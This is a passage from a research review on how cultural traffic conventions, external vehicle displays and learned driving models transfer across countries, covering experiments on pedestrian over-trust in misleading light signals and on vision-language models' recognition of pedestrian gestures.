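Hell and colleagues favour a broader explanation, based on the scores that Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist, gave countries for traits such as individualism and uncertainty avoidance. Uncertainty avoidance is how far people feel threatened by ambiguous situations. Japan scores higher than Germany on uncertainty avoidance and lower on individualism, which fits the longer waits and larger gaps in Japan. Because scores already exist for many countries, a developer could in principle use them to set a vehicle's initial predictions before it arrives in a new one.

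Sprenger and colleagues drew two predictions from this kind of theory and tested them in the virtual-reality experiment. They predicted that people in Japan would wait longer at the zebra crossing because they dislike uncertainty, and the Japanese participants did wait longer. They also predicted that the number of other people crossing would influence Japanese participants but not Germans, because Japanese culture is more collectivist, but the number of virtual pedestrians made no difference in either country. Participants in both countries chose larger gaps when virtual pedestrians crossed safely.

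Collectivism is also hard to test as an explanation for crossing on red, because it could lead people either to follow the crowd across or to obey the shared rule. People in Nagoya were less likely than people in Strasbourg to follow someone who crossed on red. A later analysis found that the Japanese pedestrians responded both to those crossing and to those still waiting, while the French responded only to those crossing. A supporter of the theory could cite either finding, so the theory is a poor basis for a vehicle's predictions about pedestrians.

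Solmazer and colleagues expected people's values to help explain how they behave as pedestrians, but the relationship varied between the five countries. In *Exploring the relationships between pedestrian behaviours and traffic safety attitudes*, McIlroy, Nam and colleagues (2020) similarly found that, across six countries, attitudes to road safety were linked to behaviour most strongly in China and least strongly in Kenya, with no other pattern. If the same value or attitude goes with different behaviour in different places, a national score can't replace observation. A national score also gives Mexico City and Colima the same number, although pedestrians behaved differently in the two cities.

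### How to separate conventions from roads and laws

A better study would vary the people and the road separately. Researchers could show British and Mexican drivers the same one-lane bridge in a simulator, once with British signs, markings and number plates and once with Mexican ones. An oncoming car would flash its headlights, and the participant would drive on or wait. The invented figures below show what the results might look like.

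| Share who drive on after a flash | British road | Mexican road |
|---|---|---|
| British drivers | 90% | 84% |
| Mexican drivers | 16% | 10% |

Here the drivers' origin changes the response by 74 percentage points and the road changes it by 6, so nearly all of the difference comes from what people have learned. To test the effect of law, the researchers could tell half the participants that the oncoming driver has legal priority and see how much that changes their answers.

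The study would also have to include both senders and receivers of the signal, so that the researchers know what the sender intended as well as what the receiver did. Some participants should play the oncoming driver, with instructions either to yield or to go first, and choose for themselves whether to flash. Everyone should use the same equipment, because Colley and colleagues found that they couldn't directly compare results from a headset with those from a web browser, even for the same crossing task.

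Sampling more cities would help more than sampling more people in one city. With about 100 participants in each group, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 60% and 40%. But if all of one group came from Mexico City, the result might not hold in Colima. Sampling twenty people from each of ten cities in each country would show whether drivers from the same country agree, and so whether a vehicle can treat the country as one locale.

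Simulators leave out real danger, so the researchers should also film real streets that match in speed limit, priority rule and crossing length. Satellite images could help them find such streets. *Scaling Pedestrian Crossing Analysis to 100 U.S. Cities* (2025) used software to pick out pedestrian crossings in such images. People who have moved between the two countries would be a further check. A driver can read the new country's traffic code on the day she arrives, but learns its unwritten conventions only by meeting other drivers. If her response to a flash changes over her first months there, the written law can't be the reason.

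## Whether external displays work across countries, and when they mislead

Supporters of external displays want one signal that means the same thing everywhere. For this to work, people in different countries would have to understand the signal at first sight, or at least learn it equally well, and keep watching the vehicle once they trusted its lights. Experiments suggest that people in several countries can learn such a signal quickly, but that many then rely on it too much.

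### One experiment in Germany, the United States and China

In the most direct comparison, researchers ran the same virtual-reality experiment with a total of 82 people in Mannheim, Shanghai and Mountain View, California. Each participant stood beside a street or in a car park while an automated vehicle approached at 40 km/h and either braked for them or drove on. Participants pressed a button as soon as they thought they knew which it would do, then the simulation froze and they gave their answer.

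Some vehicles had no display. Others had a white light band that pulsed slowly to mean "I will give way" and rapidly to mean "I will pass". A third version showed an icon behind the windscreen, either a car at a stop line or an open hand. The signals came on when the vehicle was 40 metres away. A yielding vehicle began to brake only at 20 metres, almost two seconds later, so anyone who answered before then had only the display to judge by.

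The table shows how the displays changed the share of correct answers.

| Country | When the vehicle gave way | When the vehicle drove on |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Light band raised it from 59% to 87% | Icon lowered it from 93% to 69% |
| Germany | Light band raised it from 64% to 86% | Light band lowered it from 97% to 83% |
| China | No significant change | About 81% with either display and at least 95% without, but neither drop was significant by itself |

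Overall, the icon didn't significantly help people in any country recognize a yielding vehicle, though it did help Americans at a zebra crossing. Both displays made people in the United States and China respond faster to a yielding vehicle, but the Chinese participants didn't answer correctly more often.

In interviews afterwards, some participants said they thought the slow pulse was a warning or decoration. The researchers also suggest that few drivers in China stop for pedestrians, so participants may not have expected any vehicle to yield, whatever its lights did. However, the displays seemed to help Chinese participants in the car park, where they had the most trouble judging a vehicle without a display.

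The drops in the right-hand column matter more than the gains, because a pedestrian who wrongly expects a vehicle to stop may walk in front of it. Among Germans, the light band raised the share who wrongly expected a passing vehicle to stop from 3% to 17%.

A statistic called d′ separates how well people tell two cases apart from how ready they are to give one of the answers:

d′ = z(share who expect a stop when the vehicle stops) − z(share who expect one when it doesn't).

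Here z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. For the Germans, d′ was about 2.2 without a display and 2.0 with the light band. The band made them more inclined to believe that a vehicle would stop, but no better at telling which vehicles would. The calculation is rough because the zebra crossing appeared only in trials where the vehicle yielded.

The researchers recommend lighting the display only when the vehicle is giving way. If people judged unlit vehicles as accurately as they judged vehicles without displays, d′ would rise to about 3.0, a real improvement. The researchers also consider giving each country its own display, but point out that a vehicle can't detect where the person in front of it grew up. A European visitor to Shanghai could see a familiar model of car with an unfamiliar signal.

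### Preferences, symbols and polite messages

Researchers can collect preferences online from far more people than they can test in a simulator. Wesseling (2025) surveyed 251 people in China, 239 in Germany and 220 in the United States for a Delft doctoral thesis, *Teaching Cars How to Speak Human*. Participants watched videos of seven technologies: a screen on the vehicle, a strip of LEDs, a body that visibly tilts as the vehicle brakes, a directed beam of sound, messages on a phone or dashboard, lights built into the road, and augmented reality.

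Participants in all three countries rated the screen highest for usability, and the tilting body came last overall. This seems to count against the motion view, though people may give a movement a low rating and still act on it. Chinese participants gave higher scores in general, averaging 5.4 out of 7 for usability, compared with 4.3 in the United States and 3.5 in Germany. How people ranked the technologies is therefore more informative than the scores.

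That order did vary. For warnings in dangerous situations, Germans and Americans put the screen clearly first, while Chinese participants rated it about the same as sound, road lights and augmented reality. Chinese participants also wanted to know the vehicle's current speed, which the other two groups cared about much less. In each country, around 60% preferred a vehicle that describes its own behaviour to one that advises them what to do. (The thesis's summary reverses this finding, describing it as a preference for messages from the road user's point of view.)

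Wesseling then tested six displays in virtual reality with 30 people in China and 29 in Germany, who met automated vehicles as both pedestrians and drivers. Germans rated symbols, such as a walking figure, highest for clarity, understanding, safety and acceptance. In China, no display scored significantly better than having none. Chinese ratings were high throughout, at about 5.6 out of 7, which left little room for improvement. Still, this is the second small experiment in which displays did not clearly improve Chinese participants' understanding.

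A white LED strip did not improve any of the four ratings in the two countries combined, although the white band in the earlier experiment had helped Germans and Americans recognise a yielding vehicle. The strip lit up in sections that followed the pedestrian's position, whereas the earlier band pulsed, and this experiment measured opinions instead of correct answers. Results for one light band may therefore not apply to another, even in the same country.

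Colley and colleagues describe two online studies that compared Germany and China. In one, by Joisten and colleagues, a symbol of a walking person had a consistent effect on people's trust and willingness to cross in both countries. In the other, Lanzer and colleagues tested messages from an automated delivery vehicle. Polite messages increased trust and acceptance in both countries, but made only the Chinese participants more likely to comply. Lau, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Implicit and Explicit Communication of Highly Automated Vehicles in Japan*, note that the messages were in different languages. The difference in compliance could come from the wording as well as from what people in each country expect.

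### Repeated encounters over a week

Most experiments last about an hour, but people would see these displays every day. Colley and colleagues had 24 people in Germany cross a virtual road on three days within one week. In half the crossings, the automated vehicles had a cyan bar that pulsed when they were about to yield. With the bar, participants rated their understanding at 4.2 out of 5, up from 3.7 without it, and their trust at 4.3, up from 4.0. They also felt safer and reported less mental effort.

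However, participants took 20.3 seconds to cross with the bar and 18.5 seconds without it, although the paper's discussion describes crossing times as shorter with the bar. By the end, some said they no longer paid attention to the lights, but participants as a group reported that the bar influenced their decisions more as the days passed.

The team repeated the experiment online with 15 Americans and 13 Germans, who moved with a keyboard and mouse. The bar again improved trust and understanding, with no significant difference between the countries. But the Americans walked into more vehicles than the Germans, and their collisions increased over the three days. Colley and colleagues suggest that the Americans stepped out earlier, which gave the display less chance to reduce their risk.

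This explanation is incomplete, because collisions online were more common with the bar than without it in both countries, whereas in the headset they were slightly less common with it. A collision on a computer screen is also harmless. German participants waited an average of 10.8 seconds on the pavement in the headset but only 6.6 seconds online, so the equipment may have affected behaviour as much as nationality did. With so few people in each group, the greater risk-taking is weak evidence about Americans in general.

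### When the light contradicts the motion

Lau and colleagues tested what happens when a display is wrong. They showed 99 people in Japan videos of an automated car or bus approaching at 30 km/h in a shared space, and compared the results to those from an earlier version of the experiment with 149 Germans. Some vehicles had no light. Others had a steady cyan band, which meant only that software was driving, or a pulsing one, which meant the vehicle would yield. A tutorial explained these meanings beforehand.

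Each video stopped when the vehicle was 11 metres away. By then, a yielding vehicle had slowed to about 2 km/h, while a non-yielding one was still going 30 km/h and would arrive in 1.3 seconds. In two of the twelve videos, the band pulsed but the vehicle did not slow down. The table gives the Japanese participants' average willingness to cross, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Light band | Vehicle yields | Vehicle doesn't slow |
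|---|---|---|
| None | 3.38 | 2.12 |
| Steady | 3.50 | 2.50 |
| Pulsing | 4.86 | 3.37 |

People were as willing to cross in front of a vehicle that was still at full speed with a pulsing light as in front of one that had almost stopped without a light. They also trusted the full-speed vehicle slightly more to stop for them, at 3.79 compared with 3.49. For perceived safety the scores were 3.99 and 3.61. (The text gives 4.96 for the full-speed vehicle, but it seems to have swapped two figures, since the published averages work out only with 3.99.)

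The average of 3.37 is below the midpoint of the scale, so many participants would presumably have waited. They were also rating a video and were in no danger. But the false signal cancelled the entire effect of the vehicle's failure to brake, even among people whom earlier research describes as especially careful pedestrians.

Lau and colleagues suggest that Japanese participants may have relied on the light because they tend to trust rules. They base this partly on the finding that in Japan, but not in Germany, the light's effect on willingness to cross depended significantly on whether the vehicle braked. This doesn't show that Germans relied on the light less, because if its effect didn't depend on braking, it made them more willing to cross by about the same amount when it was false as when it was true.

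A 2026 replication suggests that the problem also occurs outside Japan. In *Highly Automated Vehicles’ Implicitly and Explicitly Communicated Intents to Interact with Pedestrians*, Oehl, Nordhoff and colleagues repeated the experiment online with Dutch and British participants and compared them with earlier samples from Germany, Japan and Singapore. In all five countries, a light that showed the vehicle's intention made people feel safer and more willing to cross, but they also relied on it too much when it contradicted the vehicle's motion. The extent of this overreliance varied slightly between countries.

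### People who step out because of the light

*External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading* (Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues, 2020) reports a Leeds experiment that recorded where people walked, rather than relying on their stated willingness to cross. Participants could walk freely and see their own bodies in a room-sized simulator. Each of the 60 participants met an automated vehicle 50 times. The vehicle approached at 48 km/h and sometimes yielded. A white band around it pulsed only in trials when it was going to yield, and the consent form explained what the light meant.

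In the first 36 trials, the band lit up 18 times, and the vehicle yielded every time. In the 37th trial, it lit up when the vehicle was 38 metres away, but the vehicle didn't slow down and reached the participant less than three seconds later. When the vehicle passed, 35% of participants were on the road. Some had walked more than a metre onto it, where the vehicle would have hit them.

The light was probably the reason, since hardly anyone had been on the road when unlit vehicles drove past in earlier trials. The 35% leaves out seven people whose behaviour seemed unrealistic to the researchers because they had often walked out in front of vehicles that were not yielding. With 53 people left, the true share could plausibly be from about a quarter to a half. The participants were also young, mostly students or university staff, and knew that the vehicle couldn't hurt them.

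Trust fell to about 2 out of 10 after the failure, then recovered almost at once. For half the participants, the light had normally come on one second before the vehicle began to brake, and for the rest, one second after. The two groups were about equally likely to step out at the first failure. At the second failure, 13 trials later, some of the late-light group were on the road, but none of the early-light group were.

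Kaleefathullah and colleagues suspect that people who saw the light early had learned to pause and check that the vehicle was slowing. People who saw it late may have had too little time to form that habit, because they normally saw the light and the braking together. An early signal may therefore be safer than it seems, if people use the extra second to look at the vehicle. But the early-light group formed the habit only after a failure that could have injured them on a real road.

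A working display can still mislead a pedestrian, who may think that a light meant for someone else is for her. Emergency braking might save her, but only if the vehicle detects her in time.

### Conflicting messages on streets with several lanes

A pedestrian on a wider street may see several displays at once. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are eHMIs always helpful?*, placed 45 people beside a virtual street with two lanes of automated vehicles travelling at 14.4 km/h, four seconds apart. In each trial, the vehicles in one lane yielded and those in the other did not. The vehicles displayed instructions (WALK or STOP), descriptions of themselves (BRAKING or DRIVING), or nothing, and the type of display could differ between lanes.

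Eye tracking showed that participants looked longer at descriptions (BRAKING and DRIVING) than at instructions (WALK and STOP). With descriptions, they also looked more at vehicles in the lane they were not yet crossing. Most of the misleading signals came from yielding vehicles in that lane. People misjudged the situation more often when the message was WALK, so the wording that was clearest in photographs of a single car was more dangerous when traffic was moving in a second lane.

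Ye and colleagues counted participants as misled if they waited for an unusually short time and also spent unusually little time looking at the vehicles in the lane they were about to enter. This behavior suggests carelessness, but the measure doesn't show whether collisions occurred. The participants were 20 to 28 years old, and 35 of the 45 worked or did research in transport. People who know less about automated vehicles might make more mistakes.

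A display may also make people less careful about traffic in general. Lau and colleagues describe an earlier virtual-reality experiment in Japan that used the messages "After you" and "I will stop". Pedestrians looked around less and crossed more carelessly when the display was on.

### What instruction can fix

Instruction may explain why some displays worked in several countries while others did not. In the online experiments in Japan, Germany and elsewhere, participants had just learned the signal, and the results were similar across countries. The participants in Shanghai seem not to have been taught what the pulse meant, and some misread it. A light band with an agreed meaning could therefore become a shared convention, even where people don't understand it at first. But this is a guess, because no experiment has compared Chinese pedestrians with and without an explanation.

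People seem to learn what a display means quickly. Kaleefathullah and colleagues cite studies in which people didn't understand a light band at first but learned its meaning within a few trials. In the German headset experiment, understanding rose from 3.7 on the first day to 4.1 on the third. Without instruction, pedestrians may not notice the light. The Leeds team had to make its band brighter because people overlooked it in early tests.

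Teaching people what signals mean is harder when designers use similar signals for different messages. In the experiment in Mannheim, Mountain View and Shanghai, a rapid pulse meant that the vehicle would not stop, but the display that participants tuned with software flashed rapidly to show that it would stop. Lee and colleagues' participants chose the same cue for "I am giving way" and "I will start moving". Someone who had learned one of these codes could misread another and be in more danger than someone who had learned neither.

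Teaching people that a pulsing light means "I will yield" could also encourage them to rely on it too much. Participants in Leeds and Japan had correctly learned this meaning, which is partly why a false signal misled them. Kaleefathullah and colleagues recommend also teaching people that the light may be meant for someone else. A simple rule would be to cross only after the vehicle has visibly slowed, but then the display would save pedestrians less time.

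A standard signal also has to work for drivers and cyclists, as the light band in *eHMI for All* did when the vehicle yielded. Wesseling compared symbols in Germany and China and found that pedestrians preferred those based on traffic signs, while drivers preferred those based on road markings. A vehicle that meets a pedestrian and a driver at the same junction can't easily show each of them a different symbol, which is an argument for a light band.

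### A trial on real streets

These experiments took place in simulators or online, many with only a few dozen people from each country. Someone who rates her willingness to cross at 5 out of 7 might still wait at a real kerb. She might also trust a display more after a year of seeing it work. A field trial that recorded what people did over many months could settle both points.

Researchers could test over-trust safely with a car that always stops. A hidden driver would take it to crossings with the same speed limit, width and priority rule in several cities per country, for example in Germany, Japan and China. For each encounter, a computer would choose at random between no light, a light that comes on as braking begins, and one that comes on a second earlier. Cameras would record when the pedestrian stepped off the kerb and whether she first looked for other traffic.

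A pedestrian who steps out after the light comes on but before the car slows is relying on the light alone. Since the car stops anyway, the researchers could count these people without showing a false signal. They should begin on single-lane roads, because on a wider road the light could lead someone into the path of another car. The local authority would explain the signal in advance in half the cities, so the researchers could measure how much instruction helps.

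Suppose 2% of people step out before an unlit car has slowed. The researchers would need about 1,100 encounters with the light and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 4%. A car that met 200 pedestrians a day could collect these in less than two weeks. Detecting a difference of two percentage points between the light's effects in two countries would take twice as many encounters of each kind in each country.

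A standard display would work if pedestrians in every country started crossing sooner when the car yielded, and no more of them stepped out before it had slowed than without the display. If it worked only in cities where the authorities had explained it, manufacturers could still adopt one signal, but someone would have to teach it everywhere else. If people in one country still misread it after months of practice, that country would need a different signal, which visitors would have to learn.

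## Whether learned models misread unfamiliar conventions

A vehicle trained in one country may encounter unfamiliar local signals when it drives in another. Researchers who want vehicles to learn from local people expect it to misread some of these signals, while those who trust maps and general models expect most of its training to carry over. Several teams have tested trained models in new cities or on new datasets, and the models usually did worse. But most of these tests measured the distance between the predicted and actual paths, which can be large even when the model hasn't misread anyone.

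### Missed signals, wrong meanings and unsafe responses

Suppose a vehicle trained in Britain reaches a one-lane bridge in Mexico, where drivers use the headlight flash as Norman describes. The oncoming driver flashes to say "I am going", but the vehicle drives on and the two meet on the bridge. The vehicle may have missed the flash, perhaps because of glare. It may have detected the flash but given it the British meaning, "you go". Or it may have correctly predicted that the other driver would go and driven on anyway, for example because its planning software overestimated how quickly it could cross.

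All three failures look the same from the roadside, but they need different remedies. A vehicle that misses signals needs better cameras, or more training examples in bad light. One that misinterprets the flash needs to learn the local convention, and one that plans badly needs better planning software. A company can't tell which of these to work on from a test that counts only crashes or metres of error.

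### Predicting other vehicles in a new city

Feng, Bahari and colleagues (2024), in *UniTraj*, tested models that use two seconds of a vehicle's motion to predict its path over the next six. In one experiment, they trained a small model, AutoBot, on 10,000 samples from a single city, then tested it in that city and two others. AutoBot makes six predictions for each vehicle. Its error is the distance in metres between the real end point and the closest predicted one, plus a penalty of up to 1 if the model gave that prediction a low probability.

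| Trained in | Error in Pittsburgh | Error in Boston | Error in Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Boston | 4.1 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| Singapore | 4.9 | 3.5 | 2.1 |

Each model did best in its own city. The Singapore model had the worst average, which Feng and colleagues expected because Singapore is the only one of the three cities where people drive on the left. But that doesn't explain why the Boston model did worse in Pittsburgh than in Singapore, since Boston and Pittsburgh are in the same country and drive on the same side. Different conventions probably don't explain it either, because the Pittsburgh model did well in Boston. A more likely explanation is that the Pittsburgh recordings contain situations that the Boston ones don't.

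The gaps between datasets were larger. When a bigger model, MTR, trained on nuScenes, its error was 2.86 on that dataset and 7.38 on Waymo's. Some of that increase may come from differences in how each company records and labels traffic, so the team also compared cities within one dataset. When MTR trained on three datasets together, its error was 2.27 on nuScenes and 2.13 on Waymo's, at least as good as when it trained on either alone. This supports the case for large general models and agrees with Wayve's report that pooled training worked better than local training in every region.

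Pooling helped least where the future was hardest to predict. Feng and colleagues sorted the nuScenes samples by how far each vehicle departed from a simple extrapolation of its earlier movement. Pooling cut MTR's error from 2.73 to 2.23 on the easy samples and from 4.52 to 2.97 on the medium ones. On the hardest samples, the error barely changed, from 4.25 to 4.20. A driver who stops unexpectedly because somebody waved might well be among the hardest cases, but so might many drivers who stop for other reasons.

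The experiments show that learned predictions of movement depend on where the training data comes from. These models received only positions, speeds, headings and a map, not gestures such as waves, so the experiments can't show whether a model gives a gesture the meaning it has where the training data was collected.

### Planners moved between Boston and Singapore

A planner decides where its own vehicle should go. In *RoCA*, Yasarla, Han and colleagues (2025) moved two planners, VAD-T and SparseDrive-S, between the two cities in nuScenes. Both use camera images, so a raised hand or a flash could at least appear in their input. The team compared each three-second plan with the path the human driver took, and counted how often the plan would have hit another vehicle.

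| Planner and move | Before local training | After local training |
|---|---|---|
| VAD-T, Boston to Singapore | 1.25 m, 0.43% collisions | 1.19 m, 0.26% |
| VAD-T, Singapore to Boston | 1.16 m, 0.22% | 1.11 m, 0.19% |
| SparseDrive-S, Boston to Singapore | 0.90 m, 0.17% | 0.54 m, 0.11% |
| SparseDrive-S, Singapore to Boston | 1.01 m, 0.24% | 0.67 m, 0.12% |

Wang and colleagues, who developed NOMAD, cite this work as showing that error and collisions both rise substantially in a new city. The evidence is indirect, because the cross-city comparison includes no planner trained only in the city where it was tested. The closest baseline is a planner trained on both cities and scored on both together. Under those conditions, VAD-T had an error of 0.91 metres and a collision rate of 0.39%, and SparseDrive-S had 0.65 metres and 0.14%. Compared with those figures, error was higher in all four moves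 to a new city, and the collision rate was higher in three. The exception was VAD-T trained only in Singapore, which had a lower collision rate in Boston, perhaps because Boston's test scenes were easier.

Local knowledge may not have been the main thing the models lacked. Yasarla and colleagues' own method groups similar driving situations during training, so that a small change in the image is less likely to completely change the plan. After training this way in Boston, with no data from Singapore, VAD-T had a collision rate of 0.21% in Singapore, lower than the 0.26% it reached through ordinary training on Singapore recordings.

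With blurred camera images, SparseDrive-S had a collision rate of 0.37%, higher than after either move to a new city. A planner that does badly abroad may therefore be failing to detect what is in front of it because the streets, vehicles or light look different.

Averages would also hide a misread signal. If one scene in 1,000 contains a signal, and misreading it puts the plan ten metres from where the human driver went, the average error rises by one centimetre. Most of the differences in the table are far larger than that, so they must come mainly from ordinary driving.

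### How driving differs between four cities

Drivers behave differently from one city to the next. In *Planning with Adaptive World Models for Autonomous Driving*, Vasudevan, Peri and colleagues (2024) fitted a standard car-following model separately to recordings from Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore in the nuPlan dataset. The minimum gap to the car ahead that best matched the recordings was 1.0 metre in Boston and Las Vegas, 2.0 in Pittsburgh and 2.5 in Singapore.

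The team describes Boston's drivers as more aggressive than Pittsburgh's, but the fitted numbers are less clear. They also include a headway, the time a driver leaves to the car in front, which was 1.5 seconds in Boston and 0.5 in Pittsburgh. In the usual form of this model, a driver who is keeping pace with the car ahead wants a distance of

minimum gap + speed × headway.

At 10 metres per second, Boston's drivers would follow the car in front at 16 metres and Pittsburgh's at 7, but Boston's drivers would stop closer to it. A vehicle that had learned a single "aggressiveness" setting for each city could get either the stopping gap or the following distance wrong.

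Vasudevan and colleagues built a planner that estimates how nearby drivers behave from the previous two seconds of traffic. They trained it on three of four cities and tested it in the fourth. Its score out of 100 was lower than when it was trained on all four, by 0.08 in Singapore, 0.21 in Boston and 0.40 in Pittsburgh. Even when the other vehicles replayed their recorded paths, the largest drop was 0.79, again in Pittsburgh.

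That is good evidence that a planner can manage ordinary traffic in an unfamiliar city. The design helps explain this, since the planner takes its lanes from the map, follows programmed rules, and uses training only to estimate other drivers' behaviour. The team also found that sorting drivers into 16 styles, many more than the number of cities, worked best, and that drivers in different cities shared many of these styles. A vehicle might therefore do better to judge the driver in front of it than to assume that driver is typical of the city.

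The test also did little to check whether planners understood local habits. In the simulations where other vehicles reacted, they all followed the same car-following rule with the same fixed settings in every city. A planner with the wrong idea of how Singaporeans respond to a merging car would not have met any simulated drivers who responded as Singaporeans do.

### A simulated pedestrian among drivers who yield

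One recent experiment changed both the map and how drivers treat pedestrians. In *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations*, Wang, Ebel and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated pedestrian for testing automated vehicles. Every 0.3 seconds it chooses to stop, walk, run or step back, based on imprecise estimates of how the nearest two vehicles in each lane are moving. It earns 40 points for reaching the other side and loses 120 if a vehicle hits it, with smaller penalties for delay, near misses and effort.

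The team first moved this pedestrian to an unfamiliar map with similar traffic, then let it train there.

| Outcome | Original map | New map, no training | New map, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed safely | 82.3% | 82.1% | 86.3% |
| Did not cross in time | 10.2% | 8.4% | 5.5% |
| Hit by a vehicle | 7.5% | 9.5% | 8.2% |

The success rate hardly changed on the new map, but collisions rose by about a quarter. The pedestrian had become slightly more willing to cross and slightly worse at judging when to do so. Further training raised the success rate above its original level and reduced collisions, though not to their original level. These collision rates are far higher than on real streets, so the changes matter more than the rates themselves.

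The pedestrian next faced slower, lighter traffic in which drivers yielded much more often. No vehicle had deliberately yielded to it during its original training, although some had slowed for traffic lights or queues. It had few collisions in the new traffic from the start. After further training it walked more steadily and hesitated, ran and stepped back less. Wang, Ebel and colleagues conclude that tests of transfer should assess the style of behaviour as well as the number of collisions.

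This comes close to showing that a model keeps the meaning it learned for a signal in a place where the signal means something else. A pedestrian that had learned that slowing cars won't wait for it would hesitate in front of drivers who will. However, speed and traffic density changed along with yielding, so any of the three could explain the difference. The experiment also tested only the safer direction, from drivers who don't yield to drivers who do. A pedestrian trained among courteous drivers and then moved to a city where drivers don't yield might step out in front of a car that was slowing for a queue.

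### Vehicles at two junctions

Hu and colleagues moved the interaction model between two American junctions, which gives more detail about what carries over. The table shows how far each feature of the model's simulated encounters was from the real distribution at the new junction, with zero as a perfect match.

| Feature of the encounter | Trained at the other junction | After one pass through local recordings | Trained fully at this junction |
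|---|---|---|---|
| Time to collision when a driver starts adjusting speed | 0.032 | 0.018 | 0.013 |
| Closing speed at that moment | 0.043 | 0.036 | 0.031 |
| How long the adjustment lasts | 0.313 | 0.298 | 0.254 |
| Time to collision when it ends | 0.047 | 0.041 | 0.025 |
| Closing speed when it ends | 0.124 | 0.052 | 0.028 |

Without local training, the model matched the new junction better on all five features than the established rival model did after training there. A good method can therefore matter more than local data, as it did for VAD-T's collisions in Singapore.

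The move reduced the model's accuracy most on the final closing speed, and one pass of fine-tuning recovered most of that loss. Fine-tuning helped much less with how long drivers spend adjusting their speed, the feature the model reproduced worst throughout. Pedestrians and other drivers watch that adjustment to judge whether somebody is yielding, so an error there could matter more than its effect on the vehicle's position suggests. But the experiment included only vehicles, both junctions were in the United States, and the model had no information about lights or gestures.

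### Predicting who will cross

Tests with real pedestrians rely heavily on two datasets, both filmed from moving cars. JAAD has 346 short clips, and PIE has six hours of continuous footage. *TrajFusionNet+* (2026), which describes a model that predicts pedestrian crossings, notes that all of PIE was filmed in Toronto in clear weather. Its main results come from training and testing on the same dataset, and a further comparison uses models trained on both together. Neither setup shows how well a predictor would work in a city missing from its training data.

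*Assessing Cross-dataset Generalization of Pedestrian Crossing Predictors* (2022) tested models on a different dataset from the one they were trained on. The researchers had to leave out the filming car's speed, which a pedestrian's decision depends on, because only one of the datasets, PIE, records it from sensors.

The datasets also differ in the share of pedestrians who cross. In the part of JAAD that focuses on pedestrians near the road, 402 of 648 (62%) cross, compared with 19% in the full JAAD set and 28% in PIE. A model that always predicted "won't cross" would be right 38% of the time on the JAAD subset, 81% on full JAAD and 72% on PIE. When a model's accuracy changes on a new dataset, some of the change may come from these proportions rather than from how people in the new place show that they want to cross.

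Wang, Ebel and colleagues note that crossing predictors can do worse when the dataset, location or traffic changes. The datasets' labels also limit what researchers can test. According to *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of such datasets, PIE records gestures and distinguishes between wanting to cross and actually crossing. Researchers could use those labels to test whether a model mistakes a person waiting to cross for one who doesn't intend to. They would need similar labels from other countries to find out whether the same posture means different things in different places.

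### Whether models see gestures at all

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, are the most obvious candidates for reading gestures they weren't trained on. Tran, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Pedestrian Gesture Misrecognition*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on the JAAD clips. Only 23 of the 346 clips contained an explicit gesture toward the car, close to the 6% that Lee and colleagues saw at the roadside. GPT-4o missed the gesture or found it ambiguous in 21 of the 23.

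In most of these clips, GPT-4o missed the signal rather than misreading its meaning. In 16 of the 21, the gesture was small or quick, such as a wave at waist height or a hand raised while holding a shopping bag, and the model typically reported no visible hand movement. One nod was so slight that a researcher couldn't find it after watching repeatedly. But the model also had trouble with five clearer gestures, including hands raised above the shoulder.

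The model also had trouble with clips that contained no gesture. In 26 of 46, it reported a gesture or was unsure, often because somebody was looking at the car or crossing near it. False alarms matter because gestures are rare. Suppose a detector notices 90% of gestures and wrongly reports a gesture in 10% of encounters without one. If 6% of pedestrians gesture, only about 36% of its reports will be correct, and a vehicle that acted on all of them would mostly be responding to people who hadn't gestured.

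In *Can Vision-Language Models Understand and Interpret Dynamic Gestures from Pedestrians?*, Bossen, Møgelmose and Greer (2025) tested how well three open models classified gestures such as "stop", "reverse" and "follow" in eight short videos. They made the task easier by filming one actor against a white wall, one or two metres from the camera. The models' F1 scores, which combine how many gestures a model finds with how often it is right, were between 0.14 and 0.39 out of 1. Captions written by licensed drivers scored only 0.70, so some of the gestures were hard even for people to interpret. The paper mentions that gestures can mean different things in different countries, but all the videos used the same actor and one set of labels.

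### Recognising a gesture without knowing what to do

When the hand is clear in the picture, the difficulty lies in the next step. *SafeGesture* (Kim, Afroogh and Jiao, 2026) tested five models on 600 photographs of six hand gestures, each paired with eight written scenarios. The models had to name the gesture and choose one of five responses: stop immediately, slow down or pay attention, get help, carry on, or check with a human because the situation is unclear.

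GPT-4o named the gesture correctly 98.4% of the time but chose the right response only 53.3% of the time. A policy that ignored the photograph and always gave the most common answer for each scenario would have scored 58.3%. GPT-4o was doing more than guessing, since it beat that policy by 52.6 to 37.3 on a score that weights all five responses equally. It erred more often on the dangerous side, recognising the gesture but failing to intervene when it should have in 20.4% of cases, and intervening needlessly in 2.9%. The open model Qwen2.5-VL erred in the other direction, intervening needlessly in 33.1% of cases.

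Telling the models in words which gesture they were looking at raised their scores by at most 3.2 percentage points, so recognizing the gesture was not their main difficulty. Four of the five models also almost never chose to check with a human, although that was the right answer a quarter of the time. A vehicle built on such a model would seldom flag a gesture it couldn't interpret, though the cautious view depends on it doing so.

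Much stronger models have appeared since GPT-4o, so these scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. The study's design would also limit what a test of newer models could show. The models named the shape of a hand, such as an open palm, and then chose an action without saying what they thought the person meant, so a model that chose wrongly might have misunderstood the gesture or understood it and responded badly. Kim and colleagues, with a professor and two doctoral students, also agreed on one correct response for each gesture in each scenario, so no gesture changed its meaning from one country to another.

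Police gestures should be easier, since an official code can define them. *RSC-GestureNet* (2026) describes a system that recognises the signals of Chinese traffic police, which can override traffic lights, and tests it in low light and with motion blur. These tests show whether the system misses a signal. A system trained only on the Chinese code could still misread an officer elsewhere who uses a similar arm movement for a different command.

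*When Stopping Fails* (2026) argues that automated vehicles still struggle to recognise who has authority on the road and respond inconsistently when unsure. It also cites an independent review by the testing company TÜV SÜD, which found that some commercial robotaxis can now respond appropriately to traffic police. Commercial systems may therefore be much better than the small models in published experiments, at least at handling official signals in the cities where they operate.

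### How far the evidence goes on wrong meanings

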